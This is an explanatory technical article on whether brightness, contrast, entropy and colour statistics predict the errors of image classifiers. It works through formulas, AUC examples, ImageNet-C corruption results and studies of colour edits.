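# Brightness, contrast and colour as predictors of image classifier errors

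## What the image statistics measure and what counts as predicting a failure

Image classifiers are programs that assign a label to a picture, such as the species of a bird, the breed of a dog, or whether a mole looks malignant. Nearly all of them today are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled photographs. Developers would like to know in advance which pictures a classifier will get wrong. They can look for clues in a picture's overall statistics, such as its average brightness, its contrast (how far its light and dark parts differ), and the colours it contains. A computer can calculate these in milliseconds without running the classifier, and without anyone needing to know what the picture shows.

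Researchers use "predict" in several senses, and whether image statistics predict errors depends on which one is meant. It also depends on the kind of model. Much of the evidence concerns object detectors, which find objects in an image and mark their positions, and it applies only partly to classifiers.

### Pixels, labels and boxes

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a greyscale image, each pixel has one number, its grey value, which usually runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In a colour image, each pixel has three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and all the values for one colour form a channel. Software converts colour to grey by taking a weighted average of the three channels at each pixel, with the most weight on green.

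A classifier is a function that takes in this grid and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list of *K* classes (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025, *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*). The class with the highest probability becomes the label, and the classifier fails on an image when that label is wrong.

Counting failures takes more steps for a detector than for a classifier, because a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score, and researchers have to decide when a box counts as a hit. Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026), in *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild*, set the confidence threshold at 0.25 and counted a bird as found if the area shared by a predicted box and the hand-drawn box was more than half the total area the two covered. A single frame can then contain one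 bird found, another missed and a false alarm on a branch, so researchers usually count a detector's failures per object rather than per image, as they would for a classifier.

### Brightness, contrast, entropy and colour

Take an image with $N$ pixels and grey values $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Its brightness is the mean grey value,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

and its RMS (root-mean-square) contrast is the standard deviation of the grey values,

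$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu)^2}$$

Arriaga Santana and colleagues use both definitions, and they deliberately avoid calling the mean grey value "illumination". Images of a snowfield at dusk and a coal heap at noon can have the same mean grey value, although very different amounts of light fell on the two scenes.

Here is an image of sixteen pixels, with a bright square object near the bottom and a slightly lighter strip along the top:

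```
 75   75   75   75
 65   65   65   65
 65  195  195   65
 65  195  195   65
```

The sixteen pixel values add up to 1,600, so the brightness, which is their mean, is 100. Each pixel is 25 below, 35 below or 95 above that mean. The squares of these differences add up to 48,400. Dividing by 16 gives 3,025, and the square root of that, 55, is the contrast. *Contrast in complex images* (Peli, 1990) uses a scale from 0 to 1 for its version of the formula. On that scale, the brightness is about 0.39 and the contrast about 0.22.

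An older measure, Michelson contrast, is the difference between the lightest and darkest values divided by their sum. Peli objects that, by this measure, one bright or dark spot can determine the contrast of a whole photograph. In the small image, for example, changing a single background pixel from 65 to 5 raises the Michelson contrast from 0.50 to 0.95, but the RMS contrast only from 55 to about 59.

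Entropy measures how evenly an image uses the available grey values. A histogram counts how many pixels take each value $v$; dividing by $N$ turns the counts into shares $p_v$, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A blank image has an entropy of 0 bits, and an image that uses all 256 grey values equally often has an entropy of 8 bits. The small image has three grey values with shares of one quarter, one half and one quarter, so its entropy is 1.5 bits.

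For colour, the simplest summary is the mean and standard deviation of each channel. The means alone can mislead, because an image with a pure red left half and a pure cyan right half has the same three channel means as a uniform mid-grey one. Only the standard deviations differ, at 127.5 in every channel for the first image and 0 for the second. The toolbox described in *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (Redies, Bartho and colleagues, 2024) computes means and standard deviations in three colour models: red-green-blue, hue-saturation-value, and CIELAB, which separates lightness from a green-magenta and a blue-yellow axis. It also computes the entropy of the hues, which is high when many hues occur about equally often. Redies and colleagues warn that the choice of colour model can change the results considerably even when the image looks the same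 on the screen. Their RMS contrast uses CIELAB lightness, so it is not directly comparable with one computed from grey values.

Software for inspecting image collections routinely computes such statistics. Encord's *Data quality metrics* rank images by brightness, contrast and average colour values. CleanVision stores a brightness and an entropy for each image and flags dark, light and "low information" ones, and safenai's *Visual Features Metric* reports luminosity, RMS contrast, blur and entropy. The documentation of Voxel51's *Image Quality Issues Plugin*, a community add-on for the dataset viewer FiftyOne, says that low-entropy images typically give a model little information and that users may want to remove them before training. It offers no measurements to support this, so developers who filter their data this way are relying on a relation that should be checked.

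### The frame, the region and the object

All the statistics above are global: they use every pixel and ignore what the pixels show. They also ignore where the pixels are. Swap the object's values with those of the top strip, and the small image becomes

```
195  195  195  195
 65   65   65   65
 65   75   75   65
 65   75   75   65
```

The second image has the same sixteen numbers in different places, so its brightness is still 100, its contrast 55 and its entropy 1.5 bits, but the object has nearly vanished. The Weber fraction, which Peli gives as the usual measure for a single target on a uniform background, is the difference in luminance between target and background divided by the luminance of the background. With grey values standing in for luminance, the object's Weber fraction falls from 2.0 in the first image to 0.15 in the second. Any statistic that depends only on the histogram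 is the same for both images.

The object's contrast is an object-level feature, as are its size, its pose and how much of it is hidden. The bright strip at the top is a regional feature, a property of one part of the image, here the background. Measures of object contrast have to allow for the fact that real backgrounds are rarely uniform. *Towards UAV Detection in the Real World* (2026), which covers the detection of small drones, takes the brightest pixel of the target, subtracts the mean of a ring ten pixels wide around it, and divides by the standard deviation within the ring. A drone that would stand out against clear sky therefore scores low against foliage, where the surroundings vary as much as the target does.

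Object-level features seem more likely than global statistics to explain errors, but computing them requires knowing where the object is, which on a new image is part of what the model is used to find. Global statistics can be computed without that knowledge, so they would be useful even if they predicted errors only moderately well.

### An average effect, an association and a forecast

"Dark images cause errors" can mean that darkening a set of images lowers the model's average accuracy on them. Researchers test this by darkening the images and measuring accuracy again. The size of the effect varies widely with the task and with how much they darken the images. *AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors that search for people from the air. All of them found more than 74% of the people in clean images but found nobody at an exposure loss of 4.5 stops, which leaves about one twenty-third of the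 light. The bird classifiers in *Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026) lost little accuracy under milder darkening. Between the 90% and 30% brightness settings, accuracy fell from 96.25% to 94.17% for medium-sized birds and from 91.43% to 88.57% for small ones.

The same sentence can also mean that, among ordinary, unaltered photographs, the classifier fails more often on dark ones than on the rest. This association can hold even if darkness doesn't cause errors. Photographs taken at dusk are darker, but they are also blurrier because the shutter stays open longer, and the blur (a confounder) may cause the errors.

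In the strictest sense, predicting a failure means estimating how likely the model is to get a particular image wrong before anyone knows the correct label. An average effect on accuracy is usually not enough for this. If a researcher darkens every test image by the same amount and accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, the amount of darkening can't distinguish the images the model gets wrong from those it gets right. An average effect predicts individual failures only when it is extreme. Where a detector misses everyone in low light, as in *AegisBench*, low light predicts failure almost perfectly, which is why the paper recommends measuring ambient light on the aircraft. A warning would be useful because an operator who sees no boxes on the screen can't tell whether the field is empty or the detector is missing people.

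In their study of image quality scores, Drenkow and Unberath analyse group averages and single images separately. They grouped images by corruption (a computed change to a finished image, such as added noise) and severity, then compared mean accuracy across the 75 groups. They also tested whether an image's own score predicts whether the classifier gets that image right. An image property could predict mean accuracy across groups well and still be of little use for predicting errors on single images.

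Medical statisticians have long known that a risk factor must be very strongly associated with a disease to be useful as a screening test, as Wald, Hackshaw and Frost (1999) pointed out in *When can a risk factor be used as a worthwhile screening test?* *Limitations of the odds ratio* (2004) gives an example using the odds of carrying a marker among people with a disease, divided by the odds among people without it. If this ratio is 3 and 10% of people without the disease carry the marker, only 25% of people with the disease carry it.

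The same arithmetic applies to images. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and "dark" is the marker:

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 25 | 90 |
| Not dark | 75 | 810 |

The classifier gets 22% of dark photographs wrong and 8% of the others, a difference large enough to mention in an error report. But discarding the dark photographs would lose 90 correct classifications to avoid 25 errors, and three quarters of all the errors would remain.

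### Ranking successes above failures

Brightness is a continuous number, and cutting it into "dark" and "not dark" discards information. The usual way to judge a continuous score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots hits against false alarms at every possible cut-off. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, explained that this area equals a probability, which for image errors is the chance that the score ranks a randomly drawn success above a randomly drawn failure.

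Seven invented photographs show how the AUC is calculated. A classifier labels four correctly, with brightness 140, 120, 110 and 70, and three incorrectly, with brightness 115, 70 and 60. Pairing each success with each failure makes twelve pairs. Under Hanley and McNeil's scoring rule, a pair scores one point if the success is brighter, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. The photographs at 140 and 120 are brighter than all three failures, which gives six points. The one at 110 is brighter than two failures, which adds two points, and the one at 70 is brighter than one and ties with another, which adds 1.5. The total is 9.5 points out of 12, an AUC of 0.79. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

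AUC depends only on how a statistic ranks the images. Doubling every brightness value would not change it, and an AUC of 0.79 does not give the probability of an error at brightness 70. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) notes that when one outcome is much more common than the other, a method can score high accuracy by always guessing the common one. AUC does not reward this strategy. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, predicting "correct" for every image is 90% accurate and finds no errors, but its AUC is 0.5. The paper also supplies a natural competing predictor for any image statistic, the highest class probability that the network returns. Brightness has the advantage of being available before the network runs.

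The marker "dark" in the table has an AUC of 0.575, not far above guessing. Even markers with much stronger associations make many mistakes. According to *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies*, a yes-or-no marker that catches 80% of cases also flags about 29% of healthy people if its odds ratio is 10, which gives an AUC of 0.76. If its odds ratio is 50, it flags about 7% of them, and the AUC is 0.86.

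### Too dark, too bright, or merely unfamiliar

Whether an image is unusually dark for a classifier depends on the images the classifier was trained on. Suppose the training photographs have an average brightness of 120, with a standard deviation of 30 between photographs. An image with a brightness of 40 is then 2.7 standard deviations below the average, and few of the training images were like it. The same image is ordinary for a classifier trained on images from night-time cameras, with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. A mismatch between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on is called distribution shift. The useful quantity may therefore be an image's distance from the training images rather than its raw brightness. This cannot be the whole account, because a very dark image may also have lost detail when the camera or software rounded neighbouring shades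 to the same number, and a different training set would not restore that detail.

If errors depend on distance from a middle brightness, they should increase towards both ends of the scale, and a plot of error rate against brightness will be U-shaped. Correlation and AUC can both miss this pattern. Suppose, in another invented example, that a classifier fails on photographs with brightness 20 and 220 and succeeds on three with brightness 90, 120 and 150. The correlation between brightness and failure is zero. The AUC is 0.5, because every success is brighter than one failure and darker than the other. The standard definition of AUC assumes that high values go with one of the two groups, as *Arrow plot* explains for medical markers. Distance from 120 separates the groups perfectly, since both failures are 100 away and the successes are at most 30 away. So when a study reports "no correlation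 with brightness", there may be no relation, or there may be a U-shaped one that the correlation missed.

Sorting images into bands avoids the problem without assuming any shape for the relationship, and sometimes shows one that isn't a U. When Arriaga Santana and colleagues divided their frames into dark, neutral and bright, one of the five models they tested missed the most birds in dark frames, another missed the most in bright frames, and the other three did worst in neutral frames.

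Those models saw the same frames, so part of any such relation must come from the model. *Improving Blind Steganalysis in Spatial Domain* (2016) reports a similar result for entropy in the unusual task of classifying images by whether they conceal a hidden message. A neural network made more errors as entropy rose, while an older method's error rate stayed roughly the same on the same image collection.

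## Lowering contrast and raising brightness on purpose

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of how corruptions affect a classifier's accuracy. It consists of ImageNet's validation photographs, which cover 1,000 categories of object, altered by 15 types of corruption at five severities each. This gives the 75 groups whose averages Drenkow and Unberath compared. Brightness and contrast are two of the 15 types. Three others add noise and four blur the image.

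### What the two corruptions do to the pixels

The software package yamle includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, which gives the exact operations. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the contrast corruption computes the mean $m$ of each colour channel and pulls every pixel towards it:

$$x' = m + c\,(x - m), \qquad c = 0.4,\ 0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.05$$

The five values of $c$ are the five severities. Apart from rounding, each one preserves the image's brightness and multiplies its RMS contrast by $c$. Even severity 1 removes 60% of the contrast. The sixteen-pixel image with a contrast of 55 would drop to 22 at severity 1 and to 2.75 at severity 5.

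The brightness corruption converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of the pixel's three channel numbers. It adds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 to the value and caps the result at 1. ImageNet-C therefore only brightens images and only lowers their contrast, so a classifier's score on it doesn't measure accuracy on dark photographs.

Contrast severity 5 leaves each pixel at one twentieth of its original distance from the photograph's mean. If the mean is 128, a pixel with a grey value of 100 moves to 126.6, and a neighbouring pixel with a value of 120 moves to 127.6. Image files usually store whole numbers, so these become 127 and 128, and a difference of 20 grey levels shrinks to one. Every value from 100 to 117 becomes 127, so a texture made of those shades turns into a flat patch. Black becomes 122 and white becomes 134, which leaves 13 of the 256 grey values.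 Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEG files, and the compression may remove some of the remaining one-level differences.

The strongest brightness corruption adds 127.5 to the same two pixels, so 100 becomes 227.5 and 120 becomes 247.5, still 20 apart. But every grey of 128 or more turns white, so the differences among those greys are lost. Coloured pixels lose less because the operation leaves hue and saturation unchanged, so a bright red flower still differs from the bright green bush behind it.

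### What normalisation can undo

Classifiers normalise an image before the first layer processes it. For ImageNet networks, this usually means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both computed once from the training photographs. These constants are the same for every image, so a low-contrast image still has low contrast compared with the others after normalisation.

Standardising each image by its own mean and standard deviation would do more. If every pixel changes from $x$ to $ax+b$, with $a$ positive, the mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$, and

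$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The network then receives exactly what it would have received from the original. In principle this covers any uniform shift in brightness and any uniform loss of contrast. In practice, clipping and rounding get in the way:

| Change to a grey image with mean 128 | 100 and 120 become | What standardisation cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Add 30 | 130 and 150 | differences among values of 225 and above |
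| Halve every value | 50 and 60 | every second grey level |
| Double every value | 200 and 240 | differences among values of 128 and above |
| Brightness corruption, severity 5 | 228 and 248 | differences among values of 128 and above |
| Contrast corruption, severity 5 | 127 and 128 | most differences of less than 20 levels |

Stretching the low-contrast image by a factor of 20 around its mean turns pixel values of 127 and 128 into 108 and 128. This restores the gap between the two pixels, but the eighteen original shades from 100 to 117 all end up as 108.

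### The 2019 scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to average results over corruptions that differ in difficulty, so they divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the Corruption Error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

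which they report as a percentage. A score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet. For ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, the brightness score was 57 and the contrast score 71, both lower than for any noise or blur corruption. It would be easy to conclude that both are mild.

For contrast, that conclusion is wrong. The paper also gives AlexNet's average error for each corruption, so one can multiply back to the share of images that ResNet-50 got wrong:

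| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 score | ResNet-50 error (%), calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | – | 24 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 47 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 62 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 |
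| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 |

Raising brightness added about 8 percentage points to ResNet-50's error rate, while lowering contrast added about 37, as much as motion blur. The contrast score looks good only because it measures ResNet-50's errors relative to AlexNet's, and AlexNet did very badly on low-contrast images. JPEG compression scores worse than contrast, although it caused far fewer errors.

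Networks did improve on these two corruptions between 2012 and 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how many more errors each network made on corrupted images than on clean ones. With AlexNet set at 100, ResNet-50 scored 62 for brightness and 89 for contrast, but 104 to 107 for the three kinds of noise. Noise therefore lowered accuracy more for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet, while the brightness and contrast changes lowered it less.

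They also tried correcting images in advance with a form of histogram equalisation, which spreads out the grey values within small regions. Retraining ResNet-50 on these images lowered its mean error score over the 15 corruptions from 76.7 to 74.5, a modest improvement.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent figures for single corruptions come mostly from papers on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model while it is in use. These papers report the unadjusted model, usually a version of CLIP, as a baseline. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP labels a photograph by comparing the image with the written names of the classes. Because CLIP is an older model, these figures are weaker evidence about the newest systems.

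According to *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026), the standard protocol in this field uses only severity 5. This is a harsher test than averaging over all five severities, so the results are not comparable with the 2019 errors. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) and *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) report CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C. *Mint* (2025) adds results on CIFAR-10-C, a version with tiny images and ten classes.

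| Model and test | Source | Brightness (%) | Contrast (%) | Noise (%) | Blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C | *Bridging CLIP with DINO* | 54.1 | 17.3 | 11.1–12.5 | 15.3–24.4 |
| CLIP, ImageNet-C | *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* | 55.0 | 17.6 | 13.0–14.4 | 15.8–26.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10-C | *Mint* | 81.4 | 64.5 | 35.5–43.2 | 41.4–70.2 |

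Brightness is still the mildest corruption in all three rows. Contrast is among the harsher ones on ImageNet-C, with accuracy a few points higher than under noise but lower than under every blur except glass blur. A larger CLIP model is more accurate, but the pattern changes little. *Mint* reports that its accuracy is 35.1% on contrast, 27.4% on Gaussian noise and 41.0% on motion blur. Adaptation hardly helps with contrast. The method in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* raised accuracy from 55.0% to 56.6% under the brightness corruption but lowered it from 17.6% to 17.3% under the contrast corruption.

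Lowering contrast looks much less harmful on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C, partly because of the settings. At severity 5, the code in yamle cuts contrast to 15% for images of CIFAR-10's size, while ImageNet-C cuts it to 5%. CIFAR-10-C also has weaker noise, and its ten classes are easier to tell apart than ImageNet-C's thousand, so we can't tell from these two test sets how much each difference matters. Someone chose how strong each corruption is at severity 5, so a ranking of corruptions partly reflects those choices.

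*SwordBench* (2026) has similar results. Across several versions of CLIP, only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy at the severities it included. It excluded severity 5 on the grounds that the object is often no longer visible. I expect lowering contrast to act like the mild corruptions at low severities and like the harsh ones at 5% contrast, which would reconcile these results.

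Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2, a Meta model trained on unlabelled images. They measured how far each of nine kinds of edit, including brightness and contrast changes, shifts a model's internal description of an image. Average accuracy on the edited images fell roughly linearly as this shift grew. The size of the shift therefore predicts accuracy without labels, but unlike measuring brightness, calculating it requires running the model on several altered copies of each image.

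Vision-language models that answer questions about pictures also lose little accuracy when brightness changes. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested such models on multiple-choice questions about altered images. Averaged over nine models, the strongest darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while the weakest glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Both drops look small partly because the models could answer 38% to 45% of the questions without the image. Seeing the image raised accuracy by about 47 points on average, so darkening removed about 3% of that gain and glass blur about 17%. The evidence for contrast is indirect. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes these models as fairly robust to many common corruptions and singles out noise, blur and snow as more harmful.

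### Training on low contrast

In *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks*, Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019) separated two causes of failure at low contrast, lost detail and unfamiliarity. They tested 13 pretrained networks on the ImageNet validation photographs at seven contrast levels, from 100% down to 1%. Their formula for lowering contrast pulls pixels towards a fixed mid-grey instead of the image's own mean, so it also brightens dark images and darkens bright ones.

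All 13 networks kept their full accuracy at 75% contrast, and most did well down to 30%. At 1% they were all guessing. The researchers then retrained five of the networks for five passes through the training photographs, giving each photograph a random contrast between 1% and 100%. Two of the five show the effect on accuracy:

| Network | 1% contrast | 5% | 15% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
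| ResNet50, original | 0 | 7 | 40 | 69 | 74 |
| ResNet50, retrained | 52 | 71 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| InceptionV3, original | 0 | 49 | 74 | 77 | 77 |
| InceptionV3, retrained | 60 | 75 | 77 | 77 | 77 |

The original ResNet50 lost 67 points of accuracy at 5% contrast, and retraining recovered 64 of them, so most of the information needed to recognise the objects must still have been in the images. Unfamiliarity with low contrast explains nearly all of the loss at 5%, and about 52 of the 74 points lost at 1%. Retraining did not reduce accuracy at full contrast and changed it little on blurred or noisy images, so the networks had learned something fairly specific to low contrast.

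Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner also trained three architectures from scratch under matched conditions. Varying the contrast during training mattered most. The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, mattered less. The architecture hardly mattered, although networks with several convolutional layers before the first pooling step did slightly better.

The weights before and after retraining were more than 99.9% correlated. The largest differences were in the first few layers, which is plausible because those layers handle simple local patterns. But no single layer or filter separated the images that a network got right at low contrast from the images it got wrong. The location of the changes is a clue to the mechanism but doesn't explain individual errors.

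### Brightness in both directions

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, covered the darkening that ImageNet-C leaves out. They took 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories and made 24 altered versions of each, multiplying every channel by a factor between 0.5 and 2.9 and clipping the result at 255. Three of their six networks show the range of accuracies:

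| Factor | ResNet50 (%) | GoogLeNet (%) | AlexNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.0 | 72.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (unaltered) | 85.8 | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| 1.5 | 80.6 | 72.8 | 63.5 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 66.5 | 48.6 |
| 2.9 | 53.9 | 53.0 | 28.5 |

Accuracy peaks at or very near the original brightness and falls on both sides, so errors follow the U shape that a plain correlation can miss. Halving the pixel values lowered ResNet50's accuracy by about 6 points and doubling them lowered it by 14. Doubling caused the larger drop in all six networks. Clipping would produce this asymmetry, since halving merges neighbouring shades while doubling turns the whole upper half of the scale white, but the experiment does not separate the effect of clipping from that of unfamiliar brightness.

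The accuracies on unaltered images are suspiciously high. AlexNet gets 71.6% here but 56.5% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper. Hu and colleagues may have drawn their photographs from the networks' training set. That would inflate every accuracy in the table, and the slopes might differ on new photographs.

Swingler (2022), in *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms*, measured accuracy over 30 small steps of image damage and called the curve a degradation profile. He applied 14 kinds of damage to 590 ImageNet photographs and tested three networks. Fading to black multiplies every pixel by 0.9 at each step, and fading to white multiplies by 1.1. The profiles also track the probability a network assigns to the correct label and that label's rank among the 1,000 labels, so they can show the effect of damage before the predicted label changes.

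The networks tolerated a lot of fading towards black or white. The average pixel value had to fall from 151 to 18 before ResNet50's accuracy dropped to 50%, to 31 for EfficientNetB0 and to 8 for InceptionV3. When the images were faded towards white, it had to rise to 250 or more. By contrast, giving random colours to 8% of the pixels halved ResNet50's accuracy, as did covering 3% of them with small black boxes. These results somewhat overstate the networks' robustness, because Swingler used training photographs and kept only those that ResNet50 had classified correctly.

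### From an average effect to ordinary errors

All these experiments compare a photograph with an altered copy of itself. The object, the label and the network stay the same, so no confounder can explain the difference in accuracy. The experiments therefore show that large changes in contrast or brightness cause errors on average. The share of errors on ordinary photographs caused by low contrast or high brightness depends on how often those photographs are as low in contrast or as bright as the altered copies.

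Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner's accuracies show how well contrast would predict ResNet50's errors in a mixed collection of photographs. If half the photographs have full contrast and half have 5%, using the contrast level as the score gives an AUC of 0.85. If the second half has 50% contrast instead, the AUC falls to 0.53, close to guessing. For the retrained ResNet50, the AUC is only 0.52 even when the second half has 5% contrast. How well contrast predicts errors therefore depends on the range of images in the collection and on the images used to train the network.

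Editing an image's brightness or contrast also doesn't reproduce the other effects of real darkness. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that Gaussian noise can appear in low light, but ImageNet-C treats noise and brightness as separate corruptions. A photograph taken at dusk may have both noise and a change in brightness, and the noise is far more harmful.

These tests also do not show whether the frame or the object matters, because they alter both at once. In the sixteen-pixel image, cutting the contrast to 5% reduces the object's Weber fraction from 2.0 to about 0.07. A classifier might fail on the resulting image because the whole image is flat or because the object barely differs from its background. Separating the two would require images in which only the background or only the object changes.

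## Shifting hue, saturation and white balance

Colour edits change a photograph's colour distribution but not the positions or outlines of the objects in it. They would hardly affect a classifier that relied on shape alone. If the classifier also relies on colour, its accuracy should fall, and a colour histogram might then help to predict its errors.

### What the edits do to a pixel

Hue is a colour's position on a circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation is a colour's distance from grey. Software can rotate all the hues in an image by the same angle, or scale the saturation, without changing the value (the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue numbers).

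White balance is a camera's correction for the colour of the light. A white plate reflects more red and less blue under a lamp than in daylight, so the camera estimates the colour of the light and rescales the colour channels to make the plate look white. If the estimate is wrong, the whole photograph gets a colour cast. Afifi and Brown (2019) explain in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* that cameras make further, nonlinear colour adjustments after this step, so rescaling the channels of the finished photograph doesn't fully undo the mistake.

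The example below shows how such edits change one pixel from a red berry and one from the green leaf behind it. The grey values use the common weights of 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue.

| Edit | Berry (R, G, B) | Leaf (R, G, B) | Grey values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 40, 40 | 40, 120, 40 | 88 and 87 |
| Rotate hue by 120° | 40, 200, 40 | 40, 40, 120 | 134 and 49 |
| Halve saturation | 200, 120, 120 | 80, 120, 80 | 144 and 103 |
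| Set saturation to zero | 200, 200, 200 | 120, 120, 120 | 200 and 120 |
| Convert to grey by weighted average | 88, 88, 88 | 87, 87, 87 | 88 and 87 |
| Blue cast (red × 0.7, blue × 1.4) | 140, 40, 56 | 28, 120, 56 | 72 and 85 |

Two of these edits produce a grey image. The weighted average almost erases the berry's outline, while setting saturation to zero leaves it clear. The hue rotation makes the berry much lighter than the leaf. Most of these edits therefore change brightness and contrast as well as colour, and those changes may cause some of the drop in accuracy.

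### Accuracy after colour edits

De and Pedersen (2021), in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, applied 15 colour distortions to the 49,101 ImageNet validation photographs that have colour. Six of the distortions removed one or two of the three channels. Their "hue" distortion doesn't rotate hues. It sets them all to zero, which turns everything coloured red. Three of their many networks show the range of accuracies, in per cent:

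| Edit | AlexNet | ResNet | EfficientNet-B7, "noisy student" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 78.3 | 86.8 |
| Reduce to 64 colours | 54.7 | 76.5 | 85.0 |
| Set hue to zero | 35.6 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| Set saturation to zero | 32.6 | 67.4 | 80.9 |
| Keep only red | 4.4 | 43.3 | 74.9 |
| Keep only green | 4.6 | 44.4 | 79.1 |
| Keep only blue | 0.9 | 18.6 | 63.2 |

The AlexNet and ResNet columns are mostly of historical interest. Setting saturation to zero lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points for AlexNet, 11 for the ResNet and only 6 for the EfficientNet, which was also trained on extra unlabelled photographs.

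Keeping only the blue channel was the most harmful edit for all three. Darkness alone is unlikely to explain this, because a neutral grey pixel loses two thirds of its total channel values whichever channel is kept. De and Pedersen found that the networks assigned most of the blue images to underwater classes such as jellyfish, or to night scenes. The networks tended to classify images turned red as meat markets, pomegranates or red wine. They had learned to associate certain colours with certain classes, so the edits led them to choose the wrong classes.

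Removing colour still makes some recently trained networks less accurate. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, report that an ordinary ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% when they converted ImageNet's validation photographs to grey. They also trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a model that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. Its accuracy fell less, from 69.7% to 64.6%. It also stayed steady under hue rotation, while the ordinary network's accuracy dropped sharply at some angles. But the second network was 4 points less accurate on colour photographs, perhaps because it ignored colour, or because the event-camera model it imitated was right only 48% of the time on its own test images.

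Another approach builds hue rotations into the network's filters. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) reports that this made networks more robust to hue shifts on every dataset tested.

As with contrast, these accuracies show how well the edit would predict individual errors in a mixed collection. If half the photographs are in colour and half are grey, knowing whether a photograph is in colour or grey predicts errors with an AUC of only 0.57 for Kihara and colleagues' ordinary network. For De and Pedersen's ResNet, the AUC is 0.80 when blue-only images replace the grey ones.

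### Keeping the same label is not the same as being right

In *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues at KU Leuven (2023) measured how often a network gives an edited photograph the same label as the original, whether or not that label was correct.

This can differ a lot from accuracy. Suppose a network labels 70 of 100 photographs correctly, and a hue shift then has these effects:

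| | Same label | Changed label |
|---|---|---|
| Originally right | 60 | 10, all now wrong |
| Originally wrong | 17 | 13, of which 5 are now right |

Accuracy falls only from 70% to 65%, but 23 of the 100 predicted labels change. A network can also be perfectly stable and still useless, for example if it labels every image as a jellyfish.

Mertens and colleagues rotated hues in steps of 10° and tested five networks from the 2010s. They report drops in "relative model performance", which could mean stability or accuracy, since they measured both. Averaged over all rotations, the drop was 41.5% for AlexNet, 22.9% for VGG16, 21.4% for ResNet18, 14.3% for DenseNet161 and 11.3% for ResNet50. Performance fell most within the first 30° and levelled off at around 80°. Saturation changes lowered performance by only 4.0% on average.

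Their most useful finding for predicting single errors is that labels changed more often when the original label was wrong. In the invented table, the original label was right in 78% of the cases where it stayed the same, but in only 43% of the cases where it changed. A developer could therefore rotate a new photograph's hues slightly and treat a changed label as a warning. Like the measure Liu and colleagues proposed, this tests the model's response to the image rather than using an image statistic.

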